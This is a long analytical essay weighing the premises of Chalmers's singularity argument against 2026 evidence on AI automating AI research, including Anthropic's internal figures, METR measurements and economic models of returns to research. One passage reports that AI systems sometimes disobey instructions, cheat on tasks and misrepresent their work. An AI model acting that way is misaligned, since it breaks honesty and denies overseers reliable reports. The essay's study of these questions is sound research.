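The forecasters disagree much more about the next ten years than about the next eighty-six, the time remaining in the century allowed in 2012. For the first premise to fail, machines would have to still lack some ordinary human ability in 2112 despite a very large research effort, or a catastrophe or lasting ban would have to stop that effort. The long history of overconfident predictions in AI is a good reason not to treat either possibility as negligible, but it gives little reason to think that their combined probability is more than half.

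| What AI has to match | Reasonable range for arrival by 2112 |
|---|---|
| An average person at most mental tasks | Above 97%, and probably true already |
| An average person at every ordinary mental task | 90–97% |
| A good professional at nearly all mental work | 80–95% |
| The best people at every task, including physical work, at lower cost | 70–90% |

These ranges are judgements, but the surveys help to set the lower ends. For professional work, the lower end is 80%, which is the expert panel's figure for 2100, and there are several reasons to think that figure is too low. For all tasks, including physical work, the lower end is 70%. This is somewhat below the 2023 survey's combined forecast because some respondents assumed that nothing would disrupt science. All the ranges allow for defeaters such as war and prohibition, so the probability of Chalmers's version, which assumes there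 are none, is a few points higher.

An average person's ordinary mental abilities are probably the closest match to what Chalmers and Bringsjord's group had in mind. On that definition, the premise is much more likely true than false, and this holds under the stricter definitions too. Human-level AI must also arrive early enough for the other two steps to follow by the 2112 deadline, and there is room for that. Even on the expert panel's cautious figures, AI that outperforms most professionals is more likely than not by about 2057, which would leave 55 years.

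## Would AI build AI more capable than people?

Chalmers expected human-level AI to lead to AI+ because no computing product stays the best of its kind for long. He thought people who had built a machine as intelligent as an average human would keep improving it until, within decades, it was more intelligent than anyone.

### The argument from extendible methods

Chalmers made this into an argument about the method that produces AI. A method is extendible, in his sense, if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems by doing so. The argument runs:

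1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon have the capacity to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will soon be AI+.

Chalmers thought the second and third steps followed from the definition, so only the first needed defending. But the third step also requires the method to allow many improvements, or large ones. The definition guarantees only that the new system will be more intelligent than the previous one, and a single improvement might cover only a small part of the distance from AI to AI+.

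Some methods of creating human-level intelligence are not extendible, meaning that improving them does not produce greater intelligence. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but Chalmers pointed out that getting better at reproduction does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation may have the same limitation, because beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same mind. Chalmers thought emulation would still help, because emulated researchers running on fast hardware could look for a better method, and people could modify the emulations or learn from them how intelligence works.

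This exception matters less now than it did in 2010. Machine learning has produced the most capable systems so far, and Chalmers expected it to be extendible. Developers have since extended it with larger training runs, better network designs and reinforcement learning, and the systems have become much more capable.

Chalmers wrote that an opponent could resist the argument by claiming that people are at or near a limit of intelligence, or at least that there is no easy way to get from systems as intelligent as people to better ones. The average person is clearly not at the limit, since some people are much more intelligent than average. There is also little reason to think the most intelligent person is at the limit. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through the birth canal, but a data centre has neither constraint.

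Alternatively, an opponent could accept that greater intelligence is possible but say that people can't create intelligence much above their own level. Chalmers thought neither claim had much initial plausibility.

Machine learning has since provided a better reason for the claim about people's power to create intelligence. Language models learn from what people have written, and a system that imitates people might never surpass them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that people may struggle to produce useful examples for superhuman systems to learn from. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around this with reinforcement learning, and models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so human examples do not limit models in those fields. They could still limit abilities for which feedback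 is slow or unreliable.

Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that they saw no reason to think human-level AI could produce AI+, but they gave no argument for this. They cited Chalmers's paper, which offers such a reason, but did not say which step of his argument fails. Bringsjord's separate argument about levels of computing power does not support their view, for the reason Chalmers gave in reply to it.

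### Three claims about who builds it

Even if Chalmers's argument succeeds, it supports less than the 2012 premise. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- AI+ will exist.
- AI will help to make it.
- AI will make it on its own.

Chalmers's argument supports only the claim that AI+ will exist, because its second step is about people's ability to extend a method. The 2012 wording requires AI to create AI+, and the most natural reading is that AI must do so on its own.

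A reasonable test of whether machines made AI+ "on their own" is whether they needed any idea or judgement that only people could supply. People would still have to pay for the electricity, and the machines could pass this test even if people also owned the computers, approved the plans and watched for trouble.

AI may also be able to do AI research but not be used for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls AI research automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at the same cost. Even then, companies might keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption. If they did so by choice, that would be a defeater, and only Chalmers's version of the premise makes an exception for defeaters.

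### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic has published several figures on how much its model Claude contributes to its research, the simplest of which is the share of code. Chan and colleagues, who include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, cite company figures in which AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In a securities filing that autumn, Anthropic put Claude's share of September's code contributions at over 90%. These figures don't show who decided what the code should do.

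In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much they used AI, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale devised by Epoch AI.

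The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions of its upper levels and the results for August 2026:

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborates | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | At least 64% |
| Leads | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
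| Fully autonomous | Identifies a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with no human involvement | None |

Anthropic reported that collaboration and above totaled more than 90%, and subtracting the 26% leaves the 64%. In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work.

The rise is too large to dismiss, but the level is uncertain because Claude graded its own work. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Outsiders cannot check the grades against Anthropic's internal records.

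The 26% also doesn't measure how important Claude's part was. A few decisions may determine whether a new model succeeds, and people could be making all of them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement quoted by Chan and Huamani that METR's review of the company had concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

### Whether more code means more research

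Two 2026 studies of programmers show how much the amount of code can differ from the amount of finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This suggests that the extra code was not simply bad, though developers told to double a number may also split their work into smaller pieces.

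Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match the extra code either.

A simple calculation shows how both numbers could be right. Suppose that coding takes up a share s of the work on a release, and that AI makes it k times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

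1 / (1 − s + s/k).

If k is 2.8 and releases rise by a factor of 1.3, s is about 36%. On these assumptions, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to plan, review and test each release.

AI research has similar limits. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this does not mean eight times as much research, but that each researcher's total output must have more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with this estimate, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

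The assumption is doubtful. In October 2025 a writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

#### What METR measured

METR tried to measure the effect on research directly. It worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and compared how fast the company's models improved before and after October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

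By these figures, the increased use of AI accounts for roughly two-fifths of the current pace. If the earlier pace is 1, the current pace is 1.9, and AI contributed 80% of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7. This contribution is large, but much smaller than Claude's share of the code would suggest.

The estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

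Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

#### What researchers say about themselves

Anthropic's employees give much higher estimates of AI's effect. In informal polls, those with access to its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

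An earlier experiment supports that caution. In 2025 METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do real tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* reports that they took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The AI they used is long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but people may be no better now at judging their own speed.

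In a survey of technical workers published by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

Even an accurate figure for how much AI raises each researcher's productivity would be hard to convert into a figure for a company's overall progress. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, the company estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a gain of about fortyfold. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fivefold increase in the speed of Anthropic researchers' work would be enough. These estimates differ by a factor of eight, so staff surveys cannot establish how much AI contributes to a company's progress.

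### What AI can research by itself

Another approach is to give AI a whole research task and see whether it succeeds. METR fits a curve to a model's chance of success as tasks get longer. Its main figure is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%. It also publishes the length for 80%, which is always much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80% figure as more useful for deciding which tasks to give AI without reviewing the results.

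According to Chan and colleagues, in 2023 the best systems could complete only AI research tasks lasting seconds, but they can now complete some that take experts hours or days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says METR's estimate of the length of task Claude Mythos Preview could complete was "at least" 16 hours. That was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In April 2026, Lee had warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart of these lengths might soon be obsolete.

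Chan and colleagues report that the length at first doubled about every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. Five doublings would turn 16 hours into 512, or roughly three months of full-time work. If they began in June 2026, they would finish in September 2027 at the faster rate and in May 2029 at the slower one. Chan and colleagues tentatively expect AI to automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

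This extrapolation is less certain than the measurements. METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, and Naam's figures from OpenAI suggest that progress on ordinary research work has been slower. A three-month project also differs from a long task because researchers often change its aim halfway through.

AI has done some research well without help. Chan and colleagues mention a system that found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. In another case, an automated pipeline generated a research idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

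GPT-6 could not solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which take experienced people hours or days to solve. AI systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. A false report does more damage in research than in most work, because later experiments may depend on it. As long as people have to check for false reports, AI is not doing the research on its own.

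*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. In an optimisation problem, a score shows whether each change has helped, while someone debugging a failed training run may have no such score and has to work out what kind of fault to look for.

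AI does even worse on work that wasn't designed as a test. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own research. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, according to its *Our latest work*, although two of them led its index of AI capabilities.

Companies expect to close this gap soon. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, and Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's automation figures that puts nearly full automation at the end of 2027. The extrapolation is weak evidence for that date because it relies on a six-month trend measured by Claude.

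### How probable the second premise is

The failures of 2026 count against the second premise less than they might seem to, because the premise only concerns what happens once a machine can do every ordinary mental task, including learning a job, at least as well as an average person. Such a machine would no longer have some of the weaknesses that now make AI a poor employee, and it would probably keep the abilities in programming and mathematics that machines already have. With those strengths and at least average human ability at every other ordinary mental task, it would be a formidable AI researcher.

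An AI as capable as an average person might lack the best researchers' judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, since average people lack it. But developers would have strong reasons to improve the AI, and nothing suggests that their methods would stop working at that level.

The main reason to doubt that AI+ will exist is that some abilities are hard to check. If AI+ has to surpass the best person at everything from negotiation to choosing scientific problems, training may take much longer than it did in mathematics. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also considers that AI might get better at AI research without getting better at broader work. A war or a decision to hold back development could stop progress. Even so, if human-level AI arrives around the middle of this century, developers will have about sixty years to overcome these difficulties before the 2112 deadline.

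It is less likely that AI will make AI+ on its own. People and AI now develop new models together, and they could still be doing so when one of those models becomes more intelligent than any human. If people's judgement was essential to making that model, only Chalmers's version of the premise would be true.

| Claim, if there is AI | Reasonable range by 2112 |
|---|---|
| AI+ will exist | 90–97% |
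| AI will do a substantial part of the work of making it | Almost the same, since AI already does much of the work on new models |
| AI will make it without any idea or judgement that only people could supply | 75–90% |

If the first premise is true, the second is about 75–90% likely as Bringsjord and colleagues worded it. It is at least 90% likely in Chalmers's wording, which requires only that AI+ exist. These estimates are judgements and allow for the risk of defeaters.

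## From greater than human to far greater intelligence

The third premise goes from a machine more intelligent than any person to one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allowed decades for this step. Good's reasoning implies that each machine can improve on its maker, but it doesn't settle how large the improvements will be or how long they will take.

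### Chalmers's induction

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an induction. Call the first machine above the human level AI₁, the machine it creates AI₂, and so on. In outline, the argument is:

1. Absent defeaters, each machine AIₙ will create a machine AIₙ₊₁ whose intelligence is greater by at least a fixed amount δ.
2. Enough steps of size δ will cover the distance to AI++.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, if there is AI+, there will be AI++.

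The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of improvements can go on forever and still approach a limit. If the first gain is 1 unit, the next a half, the next a quarter and so on, the total never passes 2. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series because they require every step to be at least δ. That makes the argument valid, but as Chalmers acknowledged, someone who expects shrinking gains can still deny line 1.

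To support line 1, Chalmers proposed the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker. After 73 generations, the latest machine is a thousand times as intelligent as the first, if such multiples mean anything. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine will be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

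The thesis is stronger than the premise requires. AI++ is a finite distance away, so the gains need to last only until some machine reaches it. An upper limit on intelligence would falsify the premise only if it lay below AI++. Chalmers thought it unlikely that human brains are even close to the physical limits.

Progress might level off at other limits first, and Ord (2026) lists several in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. The best possible neural network might be far worse than some other design that nobody has found. Training data may lack what a machine needs to learn certain skills. Nobody knows how high any of these limits is, so they cast doubt on the premise but do not refute it.

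### Thorstad's objections

Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis mainly with one example. He thought the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries remained to be made. The example also concerns design ability rather than intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design such a machine.

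Both criticisms of the example are fair. However, the loose connection between intelligence and design ability matters less for machines than for people. Developers can test AI systems on AI research and train them to do it better, so design ability need not be a by-product of general intelligence. The remaining worry is that successive systems might get better at designing AI but at little else.

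Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easiest ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry kept putting more people and money into research as its productivity fell eighteenfold. Replacing human researchers with machines would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

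Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance. But whether gains look linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure them. Ord points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so when a player's rating rises linearly, their odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. There is no agreed scale for intelligence, so it is unclear whether its growth is linear or exponential.

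The third premise can be true without the accelerating growth that Thorstad attacks. Thorstad observes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. That may be too slow for an explosion, but it is well within Chalmers's "decades". At 2% growth a year, the same increase would take almost 350 years, and the premise would be false. The premise therefore depends on how quickly the gains shrink as ideas get harder to find.

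### Returns to research effort

Economists measure this with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Software is twice as efficient if it does the same work with half the computation, and cumulative effort is all the research done on it so far.

Write A for efficiency and Q for cumulative effort. If r is constant, then in suitable units

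A = Q^r.

To double A, researchers have to multiply Q by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. If r = 1, each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware stays the same. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. They face 2^(1/r) times as much work, so the next doubling takes

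2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is above 1, the growing workforce outpaces the growing difficulty and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

This derivation assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Chan and colleagues use a more general equation, in which E is the number of researchers:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much progress responds to extra researchers working at the same time. In this model r = λ/β, and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, which equals 2^(1/r − 1) when λ is 1. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1 and the pace changes more gradually for a given r, but the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is still r = 1.

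The table gives the result for four values of r, with λ = 1. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is Chan and colleagues' figure for how quickly software improvements alone now double training efficiency.

| r | Each doubling takes | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 50 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 20 years | About 3 million years |
| 1 | As long as the last | 3.8 years | 19 years |
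| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand, and fifty multiply it by about 10¹⁵. With r = 1.9, the last forty of those fifty doublings take less than a month in total, and infinitely many more would fit into the following days. Real software cannot double in efficiency infinitely many times, so r would have to fall below 1 at some point. Thorstad takes a good warning from demography, where a famous model published in 1960 fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026.

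The assumption that AI does all the research fits the third premise well, because that premise begins with a machine more intelligent than any person. If that machine can do everything a human researcher does, full automation requires only that enough copies be affordable to run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. That is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that an expert AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. If it cost ten thousand times as much, OpenAI could run the equivalent of only about 2,000 researchers.

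### Estimates of r

Thorstad's example of computer chips shows that ideas can get harder to find while r stays high, so declining research productivity does not by itself rule out an acceleration. Chip density doubled about every two years, or some 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or slightly more than four doublings. That gives an r of about 5, so each doubling of density took only about 14% more effort than the last. This figure counts spending on equipment as well as on people, so r for researchers alone would be lower, and it may not carry over to software.

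For AI software, the estimates closest to the question come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research in 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide:

- 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision
- 1.07 to 3.21 for language models
- 0.38 to 2.71 for the remaining area

Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill estimated research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area. This method misses work in neighbouring fields, and could make the estimates of r too high or too low.

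Chan and colleagues averaged the estimates for the three areas, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast after roughly a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 is doubtful, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas λ is at most 1 in most models of research. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, so the exact date changes but the conclusion is much the same.

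Other estimates are similarly scattered. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists central estimates from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and a range of 1 to 4 from a study comparing several kinds of software.

A more serious problem is that all these estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Since some methods work best at large scale, part of the gain credited to research may be due to bigger computers. With fixed hardware, r would then be lower than the historical record suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the extreme case with the formula

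C = min(A, T) · T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is training computation. Once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until someone builds more computers.

r could also be higher than these estimates. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which have been large. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to more researchers of the existing quality, though a very good researcher may be able to do what no number of mediocre ones could. On balance, r is more likely to be above 1 than below it, but not likely enough to rely on.

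### Experiments, data and training time

Even if r is high, AI researchers could run short of computation for experiments, because they test ideas by training models. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same computers, most of the researchers would be waiting to use them.

How much this slows progress depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more researchers can make up for scarce computation, perhaps by choosing their experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of computation caps useful research effort, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then need each discovery to make the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider this fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

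Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 company-years of data between 2014 and 2024 on staff numbers, wages, computation and its price. If companies buy much more computation per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to wages, computation and employees are good substitutes.

The baseline version assumes that research uses computation in general. It estimates an elasticity of 2.58, and at that value computation would not prevent an explosion. The frontier-experiments version assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, which become more expensive as the models grow. It estimates an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing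 unless they also get more large experiments. More efficient algorithms don't help, because they reduce the cost of the experiments and of the models by the same proportion.

The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed that each company spent a third as much on it as on training every year. The frontier-experiments version therefore rests on the assumption that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that its estimate could be badly wrong. The baseline result is fragile too. When they calculated the price of computation differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

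AI researchers might also get more from small experiments. If a company learns to predict the results of a full-size run from one a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But this would be a one-time gain, so AI would have to keep improving at such predictions to prevent the shortage of computing power from returning.

Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. A shortage would matter less in AI research than in many fields, because AI can learn from its own attempts when a quick test shows whether a change sped up training. In biology, AI may have to wait for living cells to grow in an experiment, which more efficient software will not speed up.

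Training a leading AI model can take three months or more. Ord argues that most models of an explosion neglect this delay, which he calls the generation time. They treat improvement as continuous, but in practice an AI system has to finish a round of research and training before its successor can start the next. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so capability cannot become infinite by a particular date, however much each round adds. Capability can still grow faster than exponentially while people and AI shorten the rounds, then settle into very rapid exponential growth, and finally level off at some ceiling.

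A minimum generation time only mildly restricts the third premise. If each round took three months and added 10%, forty rounds would take ten years and multiply the starting level by 45. Chalmers's deadline leaves time for several decades of such growth, provided the gains do not shrink.

### Separating efficiency from capability

The calculation of r treats software as a single quantity. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI objects that this implies that enough first-year students could match one outstanding researcher. Tadepalli's October 2026 model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computation.

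A software explosion needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks people still do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of computers has to cover more and more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour does not grow. In the model, an explosion requires the returns to each kind of progress to exceed 1.

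Tadepalli combined four estimates into an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold a year. The number of researchers at leading companies grew at 0.86 on the same scale, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli's capability estimate starts from the length of task that leading models can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software rather than larger training runs. To estimate the effect of each doubling, Tadepalli used the times skilled professionals took on the 96 tasks in METR's collection for which they had been timed. If AI research has a similar mix of short and long tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives capability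 returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its plausible range:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion follows | 49% |
| Efficiency too slow | 37% |
| Capability too slow | 7% |
| Both too slow | 7% |

The 49% depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so, as Tadepalli says, it is not the probability that an explosion will happen. The more useful finding is that the result depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. An explosion follows in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

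Unfortunately, efficiency growth is also the input for which estimates vary most. One of the four estimates, 0.09 a year, includes only methods that save the same proportion of computation at every scale. Used alone, it would give efficiency returns of about 0.1 and no explosion. This estimate is probably too low, because a company whose hardware stopped growing would still have very large computers and could look for methods that suit them.

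The model also leaves out the computation needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier. Two other assumptions make an explosion look harder. The model assumes that AI never takes over all research tasks, and it counts better-than-human judgement about research only as a gain in efficiency. For these reasons, it is a better guide to the years before AI+ than to the years after it.

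#### Other models of 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, examines whether an acceleration has already begun. By its rough calculation, progress will keep accelerating without more people or hardware if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' speed. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported working four times as fast with Claude. That is a gain of about 9% per point, and the self-reported figure is probably too high. These figures imply that the feedback was too weak to sustain acceleration, but Cunningham and his co-authors think it is getting stronger.

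They also show how an acceleration could be temporary. If AI can improve only some parts of the training process, progress will speed up briefly and then stall until someone improves the other parts.

The models therefore answer different questions:

| Model | Who does the research | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | AI alone, with no shortage of data or computation | Progress ten times as fast within about 1.5 years |
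| Whitfill and Wu | AI and people, with limited computation for experiments | Explosion plausible in the baseline version, but not if research needs frontier experiments |
| Tadepalli | People and AI, with AI's share always growing | Explosion in 49% of simulations |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | People with help from AI | Feedback not yet strong enough |
| Ord | AI, in rounds that each take time | Faster than exponential growth possible, but infinite growth unlikely |

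### Why faster software progress is not yet AI++

In most of these models, software gets more efficient. A company with software a thousand times as efficient could run a thousand copies of an AI+ instead of one, or run one copy much faster. Under Chalmers's definitions, neither makes the AI more intelligent. Ord therefore calls this an efficiency explosion and says that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing.

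The extra copies could look for ways to build something more intelligent. More efficient training also helps directly, because it lets the same computers produce a more capable model, but the gain may be modest. On Ho and colleagues' benchmark scale, capability rises with the logarithm of training computation. Ten doublings in training efficiency would add about as much capability as the best models gained in two years at the pace Ho and colleagues measured, and fifty doublings would add between ten and eleven years' worth.

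Nobody knows how many doublings separate AI+ from AI++. A human brain has roughly 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's brain. If a similar increase were enough to get from the most intelligent human to AI++, that would take about ten doublings, which could happen in 20 years even with an r of 0.7. But human brains also differ from mouse brains in design, and people have language and culture. If getting from AI+ to AI++ instead requires more than the equivalent of a decade of recent progress, it could take fifty doublings or more. On fixed hardware, r would then have to stay at about 1 or higher throughout, and software would have to become at least 10¹⁵ times as efficient, which may be impossible.

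The improvements might also be too narrow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow abilities that speed up AI research from the broad abilities that matter elsewhere in the economy. An AI could become extremely good at making training cheaper while improving only slowly at running a company or judging which scientific questions matter. The loop driving the acceleration would not depend on those abilities, so it would not necessarily improve them.

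Even a measure of general ability can be misleading. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake. This time would become infinite if the system became 100% reliable on a set of tasks, even though it might be unable to do anything harder. The same could happen to METR's measure of task length. A steep rise in such a measure is evidence of AI++ only if the tasks used require far greater than human intelligence.

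### How probable the third premise is

Fast software progress on fixed hardware would be the quickest way to AI++, but the premise does not depend on it. Over decades, companies will also build more and better computers. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, enough to multiply it by a thousand in six years. Shortages of money, electricity and political support will slow this growth long before decades have passed, but more hardware would still ease the shortage of computation for experiments and allow methods that work only at large scale. AI++ could therefore still be reached even if r were below 1, which would rule out a software explosion.

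The premise also leaves less doubt than the second about who would create the more intelligent system. Once machines are better than every person at AI research, they will probably do nearly all of it. An AI+ broad enough to meet Chalmers's definition would already have the judgement that current systems lack, and its makers could run many copies of it.

The strongest reason to doubt the third premise is that AI++ must be far more intelligent than humans. A machine somewhat better than the best human scientist would satisfy the second premise and could transform the world, but it would fall far short of AI++. The gains might shrink before machines reach AI++, as McDermott and Thorstad suspect, or training might stop working for abilities that no person can judge. People might also decide that AI+ is intelligent enough and forbid anything beyond it. They would have more reason to do so then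 than at any earlier point.

If AI+ arrives in the 2060s, machines better than any human researcher will have about half a century to work on building AI++ before the 2112 deadline. The chance of a software-only explosion to AI++ within a few years is perhaps 20–50%. Given AI+, a reasonable range for the probability of AI++ by 2112 is 55–85%, or a few points higher in Chalmers's version, which sets defeaters aside.

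## Must believers say what the gap in intelligence consists in?

Bringsjord and colleagues had another argument against premises that are merely probable, and they thought it more principled than pointing to slow progress. It concerns the intelligence gap, the claim that AI+ has a higher level of intelligence than people, or L(HI) < L(AI+). In outline it runs:

1. People who think the premises probable claim to know that machines on the far side of this gap will probably arrive.
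2. Anyone who knows this must know what the difference in intelligence consists in.
3. Believers do not know what it consists in.
4. Therefore they do not know that such machines will probably arrive, and they expect them on faith.

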